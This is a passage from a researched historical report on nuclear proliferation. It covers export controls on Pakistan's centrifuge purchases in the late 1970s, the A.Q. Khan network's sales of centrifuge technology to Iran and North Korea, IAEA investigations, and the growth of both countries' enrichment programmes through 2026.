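Export controls on inverters took effect on 9 November 1978, too late to stop part of the order. A consignment had left Tilbury docks in August. The official reply to a complaint, summarised in *Page 9 from FCO 372113* (2023), described the consignment as a common industrial power supply with no connection to the disputed contract. The following July, Allaun said the consignment had proved relevant after all. The trade minister, Cecil Parkinson, replied that he could not account for a decision by the previous government,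 according to Hansard's *HC Deb 09 July 1979 vol 970 c39W* (1979). Two days later, in Hansard's *HC Deb 11 July 1979 vol 970 c200W* (1979), Allaun said that a third of the order had been shipped before the ban and that the rest was finished and still in the factory. Parkinson did not dispute the figure.

In 1980 Emerson told the Department of Energy about another possible Pakistani order for inverters. According to *Pages 8-9 from FCO 961107 Nuclear Power Matters in Pakistan 1980* (2023), the company described its losses on the Weargate contract and was willing to supply them, but understood that the sale would look bad. The officials agreed to examine the inverters' likely use.

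### The Dutch steel tubes

The Dutch purchase was larger, and the government let the exports continue for almost three years. Van Doorne Transmissie, a maker of vehicle transmissions in Tilburg, took an order from Pakistan's embassy in Bonn for tubes of maraging steel, the P-2's rotor material. According to Slijper, it exported 6,200 tubes between November 1976 and September 1979. A cable from the US embassy in The Hague in September 1980, also headed *The Khan Affair*, cites 6,500 from the Dutch government's report to parliament and 6,200 from a law student at Tilburg who had identified the company in the university newspaper. Customs stopped a last batch of 300 at Schiphol airport, which probably explains the difference.

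Dutch law did not generally require a licence to export steel tubing. The Netherlands based its controls on the list kept by COCOM, the committee through which Western countries restricted strategic exports to the communist states. An official at the economics ministry told the Americans that traders were still expected to recognise possible nuclear uses and apply for a licence, but a prosecutor struggled to enforce this expectation.

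Dutch officials had ample warning. In April 1977 Slebos's former employer, Nico Zondag, gave a statement to a security officer from URENCO's Dutch partner, with a BVD agent and an economics ministry official present. Zondag said Slebos had asked his firm to treat a metal tube, told him it was for centrifuges and shown him construction drawings. Slijper concludes that these must have been Van Doorne's tubes. The BVD decided not to investigate Slebos, who took the work to a French company. Two employees of URENCO's Dutch partner came across the tubes there by chance in February 1979.

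That same month, economics ministry officials assured the American visitors that existing rules covered the items of concern. They said that only a few Dutch firms handled such goods, so policing them was relatively easy, and that they knew of no inverters or COCOM-listed items going to Pakistan. This may have been literally true, because the tubes were not on the list, but by Slijper's account the ministry had known about the tube deal from the start. The officials did admit that there were "grey areas".

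In September 1979 customs officers found that the papers for a shipment did not match the contents of the crates. Van Doorne's manager later insisted that the company had acted openly and that anyone could order such tubes anywhere. The ministry said it had warned the company orally and in writing, and it reprimanded the customs service for negligence. The ministry had another reason for embarrassment because the Dutch state had held a 25% stake in Van Doorne, later reduced to 12.5%.

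Prosecutors took Van Doorne to court. Its managers had been convinced that the tubes were for centrifuges, but in 1984 the court let the company off because nobody could prove that the tubes had been specially developed for that purpose. The court treated Pakistan's possible use of them in centrifuges as a separate matter. Both Emerson's inverters and Van Doorne's tubes escaped control because the law was based on a product's design, regardless of what the seller knew.

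### Letters to a friend in Canada

Khan described his purchases in letters to Aziz Abdul Khan, a Pakistani-born engineer in Canada whom he had tried to recruit. Aziz declined the job but sent scientific literature and spent his holidays training young engineers at the laboratory. Canadian police took the letters when they arrested Aziz in Montreal in 1980. The letters, written in an easily broken code, cover 1978 and 1979, and The Nation quotes them at length.

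In June 1978 Khan reported that his team had put "air" into the machine and obtained "the right product" for the first time. The Nation takes "air" to mean helium, used as a stand-in for uranium gas. "The right product" sounds more like enriched uranium, though Laufer's chronology dates the first enrichment two months earlier. Bellows had arrived, and a colonel had returned from Japan with a promise of Japanese supervisors. Over the following months a colleague returned from training in the United States, equipment came from Switzerland and a German team stayed for five days. Khan also expected "ducks from Russia", a phrase whose meaning is unclear.

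By the spring of 1979 Khan's mood had changed. He wrote to a friend that he hoped the factory would be producing "cake and bread" by the end of the year, but complained, "From everywhere our food is being stopped." In August he wrote of pressure in Canada, where he was probably having trouble getting inverters. He had no reason to exaggerate these problems to his friend, so his complaints are better evidence that Western export controls worked than any of the governments' own accounts.

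### The campaign of 1978 to 1981

A British ban on inverters would have been of little use if other countries still supplied them. According to a note summarised in *Pages 99-105 from FCO 372113* (2023), officials had to keep the order from moving to another country, both to slow Pakistan and to protect Emerson from losing business for nothing. On 26 October 1978 Owen instructed British ambassadors to ask other supplier governments for matching controls. On 4 November the United States sent 12 governments a démarche, a formal diplomatic request. It mainly concerned Pakistan's other route to a bomb, a plant for extracting plutonium from used reactor fuel, but it also mentioned the inverters. By August 1981 Washington had sent about 300 démarches on Pakistani purchases, according to the Wilson Center's *U.S. and British Combined to Delay Pakistani Nuclear Weapons Program in 1978-1981*.

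No government refused outright in the replies that Craig and the Wilson Center describe. They differed in how much they were prepared to do.

| Government | First response | Reservations and results |
|---|---|---|
| Australia, Canada, Italy, Spain | Broadly agreed | Canada and Italy were surprised that Pakistan might finish the plutonium plant |
| Sweden | Broadly agreed | Hesitated to control unlisted goods without more specific information |
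| Netherlands | Cooperative | Expected difficulty in learning of orders; feared criticism from developing countries |
| France | Opposed supplying sensitive equipment | Later blocked centrifuge bellows, after 1,000 had gone through |
| West Germany | Said that it already controlled inverters | Took repeated démarches to stop inverters and other nuclear goods |

West Germany was the hardest country to persuade. Its officials considered their controls "more than adequate", although Pakistan had already bought a good deal there. One diplomat doubted that Pakistan wanted a bomb and worried about headlines announcing a German-American nuclear boycott. Bonn was also reluctant to put exports at risk. Sweden's hesitation is easier to defend. Its officials needed evidence about the customer to refuse a licence for an ordinary industrial product, and Britain and the United States were sharing only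 part of what they had.

At first, Britain and the United States did not approach some possible suppliers. Britain left out the Soviet Union because it doubted that Moscow cared more about proliferation than about its relations with Pakistan. The Americans avoided Israel, South Korea and Taiwan, fearing that one of them might refuse or warn the Pakistanis. The Americans also thought that China would not help Pakistan get the bomb, a belief the Wilson Center calls a serious misjudgment.

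### Whether the controls worked

There is a strong case that supplier controls failed, since Pakistan got its enrichment plant. In December 1978, weeks after the first démarches, the CIA warned that Pakistan might still acquire the main missing components. The National Security Archive's *The United States and Pakistan's Quest for the Bomb* finds that President Carter's administration knew export controls could not disrupt the purchases enough, so it also tried diplomatic pressure and inducements. A refusal in one country also did little if another sold the goods. In the mid-1980s the Dutch denied Slebos permission to supply a Japanese lathe to the Punjab Fertilizer Company, a suspected cover for the nuclear programme. According to his lawyers, the company bought two identical machines directly from Japan a few months later.

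The officials who ran the campaign, however, had a smaller goal, which Richard Williamson of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency explained in an August 1981 report. Each refusal would force Pakistan, which was short of engineers and managers, to make something it had planned to buy. Williamson judged the effort relatively successful against enrichment, citing centrifuge rotors that Switzerland had stopped. His agency estimated the resulting delay at two years.

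The agency was judging its own work, and nobody can observe how fast Pakistan would have gone without the campaign. The dates are consistent with such a delay. Khan hoped to be producing by the end of 1979, and Pakistan first had enough enriched uranium for a bomb in the mid-1980s. Part of that gap is the time enrichment takes, since a thousand centrifuges supplying 2 SWU a year each would need about two and a half years to enrich enough uranium for one weapon. Broken machines and inexperience must explain some of the rest. A two-year delay is therefore possible but looks like the upper end of what controls could have achieved.

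Controls also made buying more expensive. Pakistan was willing to pay, and the money went to intermediaries whose business was evading controls. OPAK, the letterbox company between Philips and Islamabad, made a profit of 450,000 guilders in 1981. Burdess warned in 1978 that a refusal would make Pakistan more secretive, and Slijper thinks Slebos became more important after the Dutch closed most of the legal route in 1979. Similar intermediaries later supplied Khan's foreign customers.

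On balance, the campaign to block sales to Pakistan was worth the effort, since it required little of the supplier countries and probably delayed the program by at least a year. The worst failures happened before the campaign began or where governments had not yet acted on it. Pakistan bought its first inverters and most of its Dutch tubes when no law clearly forbade the sales.

### The gaps that governments closed later

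Britain wanted the Nuclear Suppliers Group to add items such as inverters to its list, but the group took years to agree. In the meantime, the Zangger Committee, which had written the original trigger list, added a detailed description of centrifuge parts to that list in 1984. The parts included rotor tubes, bellows and inverters made for centrifuge motors. Buyers could no longer avoid the list by buying a centrifuge in pieces, but a seller could still claim that a part had not been designed for a centrifuge.

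The Nuclear Suppliers Group removed that defence in 1992 by adopting a list of dual-use items, which have both civilian and nuclear uses. It acted after inspectors discovered how much ordinary industrial equipment Iraq had bought for its own bomb programme. The list defines inverters and maraging steel by what they can do, so it no longer matters what their designers intended them for.

Catch-all controls require a licence for any item, listed or not, if the exporter knows or suspects that it is for a weapons programme. The European Union adopted such a rule in 1994, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group added the principle to its guidelines in 2004, after Khan's confession. Under a catch-all rule, Emerson would have needed a licence in 1976, because Harris suspected what the inverters were for. Van Doorne could not have relied on the argument that saved it in 1984, because its managers believed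 that the tubes were for centrifuges. The rule is much less effective when the seller honestly believes an intermediary's claim that the goods are for a textile mill.

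## Iran: drawings and parts sold from 1987

By the mid-1980s, the businessmen who bought centrifuge parts for Pakistan knew which European firms made each part and how to get it past customs. Pakistan was starting to need their help less because it had enough enriched uranium for a bomb and was replacing its P-1 centrifuges with the P-2. This left Khan's laboratory, KRL, with old P-1 machines, spare parts and a full set of working papers for the design.

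Little direct evidence shows how the network moved from buying to selling, and whether Pakistan's leaders approved is disputed. The goods suggest that the network began by selling what Pakistan no longer wanted. Many of the papers that reached Iran dated from the late 1970s and early to mid-1980s, when Pakistan was building its own plant. Uranium dust on the parts later suggested that some were second-hand.

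### The 1987 offer

Western firms' nuclear contracts in Iran, worth about $10 billion, lapsed after the 1979 revolution. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions of Security Council* (2007), Iran then failed to find a company to finish its power reactor at Bushehr or to buy research reactors from Argentina, China, India or the Soviet Union. Iranian officials told inspectors that in the mid-1980s they decided to get enrichment technology on the black market. On 28 February 1987 the president of the Atomic Energy Organization of Iran (AEOI) wrote to the prime minister about the plan and asked for full confidentiality. The prime minister endorsed it on 5 March.

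Representatives of Iran and the Khan network met in Dubai in 1987. The Washington Post listed those present as three Iranian officials, a Sri Lankan businessman named Mohamed Farouq and a German, Heinz Mebus, according to *1987 Meeting Between Iran and AQ Khan Network* (Lewis, 2005).

The only known record of the offer is a handwritten page that Iran showed inspectors in January 2005. It had no date, name, signature or address, as Pierre Goldschmidt, the IAEA's head of safeguards, told the agency's board (Goldschmidt (2005), in *Statement of the DDG-SG In the June 2005 Board of Governors' Meeting*). The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2005) lists what was on it:

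- a disassembled centrifuge, with drawings and production specifications
- drawings and calculations for a "complete plant"
- materials for 2,000 centrifuges
- vacuum and electric drive equipment, a liquid nitrogen plant and a water purification plant
- a full set of workshop equipment
- equipment for converting uranium back from gas and casting it.

At 2 SWU a year each, 2,000 centrifuges would need about 16 months to enrich enough uranium for one bomb. A large power reactor needs more than 100,000 SWU a year, and this plant would have supplied 4,000. Iran could have wanted it as a pilot plant for a larger one. The casting equipment is harder to explain as part of a power programme, because the Bushehr reactor runs on uranium oxide and does not use cast metal. The IAEA said in 2007 that it could not yet draw conclusions about the original purpose of parts of the programme.

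Iran maintains that it took only a small part of the offer: some components of two disassembled centrifuges, plus drawings and specifications. It says it bought several other items on the list directly from other suppliers. The IAEA interviewed members of the network, checked purchasing records and concluded that this account was consistent with what it knew. It never learned who wrote the page, and its reports do not give a price.

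Iran's small purchase included the P-1 drawings and plans for cascades of various sizes, including a layout with six cascades of 168 machines each. Iran therefore had the outline of a plant about 20 years before it could run one.

### The uranium metal document

One of the papers, a 15-page document unrelated to centrifuges, describes how to turn UF6 into uranium metal and cast the metal into hemispheres, a shape with few uses outside a weapon. Iran says the document arrived with the P-1 papers in 1987 and that nobody there had asked for it.

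Iran's claim that nobody asked for the document is plausible. The sellers had offered casting equipment and might well have added the instructions to advertise it. Inspectors also found no sign that Iran had ever tried the process. Its conversion plant at Isfahan was supposed to include a small line for turning UF6 into metal, but inspectors confirmed in 2007 that Iran had not built it. But the claim rests on Iran's word, and Iran kept the document for 18 years. It disclosed the document only in the autumn of 2005, two years after sending the IAEA what it called a full picture of its nuclear activities.

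Inter Press Service later accused the IAEA of reopening a settled question, arguing that in November 2007 the agency had already accepted Iran's account of the 1987 deal. But that finding covered only the P-1 technology. In the same report, the IAEA said it had shared the metal document with Pakistan and was seeking more information. Pakistan replied that an identical document existed there, the IAEA reported in May 2008. This shows where the document came from, but not whether Iran had requested it.

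Libya later received far more, including drawings of a bomb. Press reports sometimes failed to make this difference clear. In November 2004 the New York Times wrote that, according to the CIA, the network had supplied Iran with "weapons components". Kerr (2004) pointed out in *Pakistan Aided Iran With Centrifuge Technology* that the CIA was referring to centrifuge parts.

### A second sale and a free set of drawings

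For several years Iran did little with its purchase. It assigned three researchers to the project and, by its own account, had no contact with the sellers between 1987 and 1993.

Iran says the network then approached an Iranian company with a new offer. Members of the network disputed this to inspectors, and in 2007 the IAEA still could not say which side had approached the other first. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2004), Iran received components for 500 centrifuges and another set of P-1 drawings, apparently a duplicate of the one it already had. The agency later determined that Libya had originally ordered most of these items. The network evidently had more than one customer by then and could move stock between them. According to the Acronym Institute, Malaysian police valued the parts sold to Iran in the mid-1990s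 at millions of dollars.

Iran's account of the shipment dates kept changing. A former AEOI official remembered shipments in March 1994 and July 1996, but the shipping papers were for 1994 and 1995 and showed parts arriving from January 1994. When the IAEA asked about this, Iran checked an official's passport and found that he had made two trips on the matter in 1993. Goldschmidt told the board that this contradicted what Iran had said before. Inspectors cared about such details because if Iran had left out a meeting, it might also have left out a delivery.

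Many of the parts were bad. The network had to replace the rotor bellows, and Iranian officials kept returning with complaints and technical questions. Iran counted 13 official meetings between 1994 and 1999. At one of them, in Dubai in 1996, the network gave Iran a full set of general drawings for the better P-2 design to make up for the poor quality of the P-1 parts. Key members of the network confirmed this to the IAEA.

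Iran left the P-2 out of its supposedly full declaration of October 2003. In January 2004 it admitted having the drawings and said that nobody had worked on them until 2002, when the AEOI hired a private contractor. The contractor decided that Iran could not make maraging steel cylinders with bellows, so he designed a shorter rotor in carbon composite. By mid-2003 he had made seven rotors and tested some without uranium. He also asked a European intermediary about buying 4,000 magnets and hinted at much larger orders to get a better price.

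In 2004 the IAEA doubted that the drawings had lain untouched for so long, because the contractor had adapted them so quickly. By 2007 it had studied his contract and logbooks and found no credible evidence that Iran had bought P-2 machines or parts in the 1990s. Someone could still have studied the drawings without buying anything. But Iran had few people on the project and could not yet make a reliable P-1, so the drawings probably did lie untouched.

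### How inspectors traced the parts

In February 2003, after public reports about a secret site at Natanz, Iran acknowledged that it was building two enrichment plants there. It said its engineers had started in 1997 and had relied on published literature, computer simulation and tests without uranium. The IAEA's centrifuge experts examined what Iran had built and concluded that this account could not be true. That August, Iran changed the start date to 1985 and admitted that it had received drawings through an intermediary.

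Iran had tested centrifuges at the Kalaye Electric Company, a workshop in Tehran. It refused inspectors access in February 2003 and refused to let them take samples in March. By the time they could swab surfaces for samples in August, Iran had removed the equipment and renovated part of the site. However, uranium particles are very hard to remove completely, and a laboratory can measure the enrichment of a single particle. The IAEA eventually took about 300 samples at Kalaye and other sites.

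They contained particles enriched to as much as 70%, though Iran said it had never gone beyond 1.2% with its centrifuges. Either Iran was hiding enrichment work or enriched material, or the parts had been contaminated before they arrived. Several of the results that the IAEA published in 2004 favoured contamination:

- Imported parts carried both low and highly enriched uranium, while parts made in Iran carried mostly low enriched uranium.
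- Particles of about 54% turned up on imported parts and on rotors assembled from them.
- Samples from Kalaye and from the imported parts contained practically no depleted uranium, which inspectors would expect to find if Iran had done the enrichment there.
- Many particles contained extra uranium-236, which forms in reactors. This suggested that someone had enriched recycled reactor fuel.

Other results did not fit as well. Uranium particles enriched to about 36% were concentrated in one room at Kalaye, and data from the main supplier country suggested that some of the highly enriched particles had come from elsewhere.

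To check Iran's explanation, the IAEA needed samples from the supplier's equipment. On 21 May 2005 it received centrifuge parts from a country that Goldschmidt did not name. Dawn's *Islamabad IAEA review findings on uranium* identifies the country as Pakistan and reports that the findings supported Iran's explanation. Mohamed ElBaradei, the IAEA's director general, told the board that the results tended "on balance" to support a foreign origin for most of the highly enriched particles, and he credited Pakistan's cooperation (*Introductory Statement by Director General Mohamed ElBaradei to the Board of Governors*).

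Pakistan chose which parts to send, which weakens the comparison, but it had no obvious reason to fake a match that implicated its own laboratory. A bigger weakness is that the match did not account for every particle. In November 2005 the IAEA was still looking for the source of the low enriched particles and some of the highly enriched ones. The evidence therefore leaves some room for undeclared work in Iran, but it shows that Iran's parts had been in or near equipment that handled highly enriched uranium, almost certainly in Pakistan. Previous use would also help explain why so many of the parts were poor.

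### From the P-1 to Iran's own models

Iran first fed uranium gas into a centrifuge in 1999, twelve years after it bought the drawings. It blamed the delay on trouble making P-1 components and reliable machines, and the questions its engineers asked the network support this explanation. Around 1998 it brought in researchers from Amir Kabir University in Tehran. Once the P-1 worked, Iran bought maraging steel, high-strength aluminium and vacuum equipment abroad and had its own workshops make the components for the resulting machine, the IR-1. Military industrial organisations owned most of the workshops, although Iran told the IAEA that only the AEOI had carried out the programme.

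Construction at Natanz began in 2001, with plans for more than 50,000 centrifuges. The table shows how the programme grew. All machine counts after 2002 are based on IAEA inspections. The 2021 and 2024 counts come from the Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring Report November 2021* (2021) and *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring Report November 2024* (2024).

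| Date | Centrifuges | Highest enrichment at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | up to 19 under test at Kalaye | 1.2%, according to Iran |
| November 2007 | 2,952 IR-1s at Natanz | 4.0% measured; 4.8% according to Iran |
| Late 2013 | about 19,000, mostly IR-1s | 20% |
| January 2016 | about 6,100 IR-1s | 3.67% |
| November 2021 | a new cascade of 166 IR-6s at Fordow | 60% |
| Late 2024 | nearly 11,700 of the newer models | 60% |

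In 2007 the centrifuges ran poorly, and Iran fed them less gas than a plant of that design should take. The drop by 2016 followed Iran's 2015 nuclear agreement with six powers. After the United States left the agreement in 2018, Iran expanded again, mostly with newer machines.

These newer models began with the P-2. In February 2008 inspectors found Iran testing the IR-2 with uranium gas at Natanz. Iran Watch's *IAEA Reports on New Centrifuge, Nuclear Weapon Evidence* (2008) describes it as based on the P-2 but with a thin carbon rotor, the material the contractor had also chosen in 2002. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran’s nuclear effort detailed* reported that a new type being tested that spring could work five times faster than the old one. Later models such as the IR-6 owe much more to Iranian engineers than to Khan.

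The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026) estimates that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60% by 13 June 2025. This contains about as much uranium-235 as ten of the IAEA's significant quantities. By the separative work formula, uranium at 60% has already had about 97% of the work needed to reach 90%. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of February 2025 IAEA Iran Verification Report* (2025) calculated that Iran could turn the smaller stock it held in early 2025 into enough weapon-grade uranium for seven bombs in three weeks.

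### How many years the network saved Iran

Iran took 20 years to get from its first drawings to a plant with thousands of machines. Compared with Kemp's two-year average for national programmes, this makes the drawings look like a very poor purchase. As with Pakistan, the jointed rotor might even have delayed Iran's programme.

But Iran put little effort into the project at first, with only three researchers until 1993 and few more until 1997. Counting from 1997, it had gas in a centrifuge within about two years and a cascade of 164 machines nearly ready within six. Iran also had less industrial skill than most of the countries in Kemp's comparison. In 2002 its own contractor still thought the country couldn't make bellows in maraging steel. Its engineers could, however, copy the parts they had for 500 centrifuges and ask questions at the meetings.

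Iran would probably have tried centrifuges even without the network's offer, because it began searching the technical literature in 1985, two years earlier. Some of the laser enrichment equipment it tried to buy elsewhere never worked properly, and some never fully arrived. Laser enrichment is harder than centrifuge enrichment, so these failures show only that Iran struggled without good outside help.

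A reasonable guess is that the network saved Iran three to five years, mainly through what it delivered in the 1990s, though the figure could easily be several years higher or lower. The P-2 drawings may have helped Iran more than everything it paid for. A contractor who first saw them in 2002 had working rotors within about a year, and the design led to machines that Iran was still building two decades later.

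### The strikes and what Iranians know

Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites between 13 and 24 June 2025, and the United States joined on 22 June. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating, according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear* (Murphy, 2026). At least 14 nuclear scientists reportedly died. Israel's ambassador to France argued that losing them would seriously damage Iran's ability to rebuild.

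Agahi (2026) disagrees in *You can destroy a facility. What about knowledge?*, arguing that killing experts may slow the work for a while but leaves the institutions that trained them and the knowledge they passed on. Her example is Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, a leading nuclear scientist assassinated in November 2020. After his death, Iran's parliament ordered more enrichment and more advanced centrifuges. This is better evidence of political backlash than of surviving expertise, because a parliament can order centrifuges even if no one can build them.

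Iran's own history supports her case better. In the 1990s it had drawings, parts and almost nobody with experience, and it took years to get one centrifuge working. By 2024 it had installed nearly 11,700 of the newer models, which takes a large workforce of machinists, assemblers and operators. Fourteen deaths, even of senior people, cannot undo that experience. Skills fade if nobody uses them, so a programme shut for a decade or more might have to relearn a good deal. Over a few years, Iran's main obstacles are more likely to be getting materials and machine tools, and finding somewhere to work without being bombed again.

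Iran may not have to start from nothing. Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* judges that some centrifuges probably survived, possibly at a fourth enrichment plant that inspectors have never seen. Iran declared the plant, located at Isfahan, on 12 June 2025. The IAEA planned to visit the next day, but the bombing began that day. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) quotes a confidential IAEA report of November 2026 saying that the agency still did not know the plant's exact location or whether it held nuclear material.

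The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026. That autumn, Iran let inspectors visit only the undamaged power station at Bushehr. The 60% uranium remains unaccounted for, though the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, said in March that he believed much of it was in tunnels at Isfahan. If Iran can recover it, a fairly small number of surviving centrifuges could finish enriching it. Nobody outside Iran knows how many survive. The IAEA lost access to the workshops that make and assemble them in February 2021, more than four years before the first bombing.

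## North Korea, and how far the Pakistani state was involved

Iran paid the network in money, while North Korea could also offer ballistic missiles, which Pakistan's army wanted because they could carry a nuclear warhead to Indian cities. Prime Minister Benazir Bhutto visited Pyongyang in December 1993. Over the next few years KRL received North Korea's Nodong missile and help in making a Pakistani version, the Ghauri, which Pakistan first tested in April 1998. *The A.Q. Khan Illicit Nuclear Trade Network and Implications for Nonproliferation Efforts* (Albright and Hinderstein, 2006) identifies North Korea as the customer whose nuclear purchases Pakistan's government most probably knew about or approved.

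### What Pakistan sent

Khan travelled to North Korea, and North Koreans visited KRL until at least 2001. Official Pakistani statements describe these visits as cooperation on conventional weapons.

Pervez Musharraf, the general who took power in October 1999, nevertheless confirmed that Khan had sent centrifuges. In August 2005 he told the Kyodo news agency that they were "parts and complete", but that he did not remember the number, according to Arms Control Wonk's *Musharraf On Khan & North Korea*. The next month he gave the New York Times a figure, which AFP (2005) quotes as "probably a dozen" and VOA reports as more than a dozen. In his memoir, *In the Line of Fire* (2006), he wrote that Khan had supplied nearly two dozen, both P-1s and P-2s, along with a flow meter, special oils and coaching that included visits to secret centrifuge plants. All these figures come from Pakistan's interrogation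 of Khan. Since they embarrassed Pakistan, the true number was probably at least as high as the lowest of them.

A dozen centrifuges, even at 5 SWU a year each, would need about 90 years to enrich enough uranium for one bomb. They were valuable as samples, and American officials told the New York Times that they would have allowed North Korea to copy the design. The coaching its engineers received may have mattered as much as the machines. The engineers got the P-2 itself and saw a working plant, while Iran got only drawings of the P-2.

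What Khan received in return is less certain. Musharraf insisted that Pakistan had paid for the missiles in cash. *The Secret Treachery of A.Q. Khan* (Pollack, 2012) reports Khan's later admission that centrifuges were part of the payment, and *A New Enrichment Plant At Yongbyon?* (Lewis and Lair, 2025) describes a barter of P-2 centrifuges for Nodong missiles. An unnamed specialist whose analysis appears in Arms Control Wonk's *Memo from Jon Byong Ho* (2011) suggests that Pakistan may have bought the missiles for cash but traded centrifuges for the factory to build them. Khan also reportedly told a senior general that he had supplied North Korea in the 1980s with equipment it could not use. If so, the nuclear trade began before the missile deal.

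North Korea long denied having a centrifuge programme. It has also denied receiving a bomb design, and no public evidence contradicts that. Musharraf said in 2005 that his investigators had not determined whether Khan gave North Korea the design that inspectors found in Libya. People suspect that Khan gave North Korea a design, mainly because he supplied one to Libya and offered one to Iraq.

### How the programme grew

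In October 2002 James Kelly, an American assistant secretary of state, told officials in Pyongyang that Washington knew about a secret enrichment programme. His delegation believed that the North Koreans had admitted it, but North Korea soon denied this. Within months it expelled the IAEA's inspectors, announced that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty and restarted a plutonium reactor that a 1994 agreement had frozen. The IAEA's board asked North Korea about enrichment in 2002 and 2003, and the IAEA later reported that it had received no information.

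North Korea's purchases abroad are better evidence than a disputed conversation. In April 2003 European authorities stopped 22 tonnes of aluminium tubes that a German company had shipped on a French cargo vessel. The shipping papers named a Chinese aircraft maker, but German investigators concluded that the real customer was North Korea. The tubes matched the outer casings of the German centrifuge on which the P-2 was based. The shipment was far larger than North Korea would have needed to study a few samples, so it was evidently preparing to build centrifuges in large numbers. In 2011 the IAEA reported that North Korea had also tried to buy vacuum components, electronics and computer-controlled machine tools. The Foreign Policy Association quotes the agency's conclusion that some of the enrichment technology had come through a "clandestine supply network", evidently Khan's.

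North Korea first publicly admitted to an enrichment programme in June 2009, according to Arms Control Today's *N. Korea Reveals Uranium-Enrichment Plant*. On 12 November 2010 it showed three visitors from Stanford University an enrichment plant at Yongbyon, its main nuclear complex. One of them, Siegfried Hecker, had directed the American nuclear weapons laboratory at Los Alamos. He had expected a couple of dozen centrifuges but saw 2,000 and an "ultramodern control room", as he wrote for the American Physical Society.

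Hecker's hosts told him that the rotors were maraging steel and that each machine supplied 4 SWU a year. Both details fit the P-2. Lewis and Lair add that the first two halls at Yongbyon are as long inside as the original halls at Kahuta, though cascades of similar machines might need similar halls. In 38 North's *A Closer Look at North Korea’s Enrichment Capabilities and What It Means* (2024), Hecker and Robert Carlin point out that nobody has independently confirmed the rotor material. If the rotors were aluminium, estimates of North Korea's capacity would be four times too high. They also concluded that North Korea must already have had another plant, because nobody would build the Yongbyon hall without first testing the machines in cascades.

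Lewis and Lair think the earlier plant was at Kangson, near Pyongyang, though Carlin and Hecker wrote in 2024 that this was still disputed. The table gives Lewis and Lair's estimates from 2025, except for the last plant's opening date, which comes from later reports.

| Plant | Completed | Estimated centrifuges |
|---|---|---|
| Kangson | 2003 | 3,936 |
| Yongbyon, first hall | 2010 | 1,968 |
| Yongbyon, second hall | 2013 | 2,624 |
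| Yongbyon, annex | 2022 | 1,968 |
| Kangson, annex | 2024 | 1,968 |
| Yongbyon, second plant | 2026 | 3,936 to 5,248 |

North Korea published its first photographs of centrifuges in September 2024. 38 North's *First Look at North Korea’s Uranium Enrichment Capabilities* (2024) describes the machines as more advanced than the P-2 and probably a North Korean design. Lewis and Lair, however, think they look consistent with the P-2. Carlin and Hecker suspect that the machines have new rotors but produce only modestly more output.

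Davenport's *North Korea Unveils New Enrichment Facility* (2026) reports that Kim Jong Un visited a new plant in June 2026 and said that North Korea's capacity to produce weapons-grade material had more than doubled in five years. The Korea Times' *North Korea builds new Yongbyon uranium enrichment facility, IAEA says* (2026) reports that the IAEA identified the building as a second enrichment plant at Yongbyon with room for 28 cascades. Kim's claim looks roughly right, because with 28 cascades there, Lewis and Lair's estimates add up to 17,056 centrifuges, exactly twice the number they give for the plants completed before 2021.

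The treaty-verification research group VERTIC puts the total capacity at 90,900 SWU a year. That is a third more than Lewis and Lair's centrifuges would supply, so VERTIC presumably assumes more machines or better ones. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *New enrichment facility in North Korea* (2026) gives the corresponding output as about 375 kg of weapon-grade uranium, or 13 of the IAEA's significant quantities. By late October 2026 North Korea had finished the exterior of another extension at Yongbyon, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea external works on enrichment facility extension complete* (2026). The IAEA has had no inspectors in the country since 2009, and outside analysts depend heavily on satellite images and photographs that North Korea chose to release.

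North Korea displayed 2,000 centrifuges ten years after the last shipment that Khan described. Iran took 20 years to go from its first drawings to a plant with thousands of centrifuges. North Korea may have started earlier than anyone knows, but the complete P-2s and the visits to KRL probably explain part of its faster progress.

### Khan's changing testimony

Khan was the person best placed to explain who had approved these transfers, and he gave several incompatible answers:

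- **December 2003:** in a letter to his wife, written in case of his arrest, he claimed that a top general had accepted $3 million from North Korea through him and then told him to supply "some drawings and machines".
- **February 2004:** on television, he took sole responsibility.
- **July 2008:** he said that Pakistani security officials had supervised the loading of centrifuges onto a North Korean plane in 2000, as Ahmad (2008), in *Qadeer links Musharraf to nuke delivery*, reported.
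- **Later the same day:** on Pakistani television, he said Musharraf had already revealed the secret in his memoir, according to Dawn.

At other times he also blamed foreign suppliers, and said that the military's nuclear security agency had written his confession. The letter to his wife is the most useful of these statements because he wrote it before his detention and it includes an admission against himself. He noted in the margin that he "must have got money" for the sale to Iran, about $1 million. But the letter also contained instructions for passing his version to friendly journalists, so he was already preparing a defence.

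### The aircraft and the 1998 letter

In 2011 the Washington Post reported on another letter, which Khan had given to the British journalist Simon Henderson. The letter is dated 15 July 1998 and bears the apparent signature of Jon Byong Ho, who ran North Korea's military procurement. TIME quotes the main passage, in which Jon tells Khan that $3 million has gone to the army chief, Jehangir Karamat, and half a million dollars and three sets of jewellery to another general, Zulfiqar Khan. Jon also asks for the agreed documents and components to go back on the plane bringing missile parts to Pakistan.

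Both generals denied taking money. Pakistani officials pointed out that the letter had no letterhead or seal, and one asked The Independent who would pay a bribe and then confirm it in writing. Karamat told Reuters he would have had to be mad to approve such a transfer, according to The Express Tribune's *N Korea bribed Pakistan for nuclear secrets*.

American government experts thought the signature looked authentic and the contents fitted what they knew, according to the Post's story in The National. Olli Heinonen, who had led the IAEA's investigation of the network, said North Korean notes typically had no letterhead. He had also heard senior Pakistanis describe similar payments. The specialist on Arms Control Wonk found details that Khan was unlikely to invent. In the letter, Khan runs the trade himself, although by 2011 he was blaming others. The letter also describes Pakistan's military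 intelligence service, the ISI, opposing the trade and trying to kill North Korea's representative in Pakistan.

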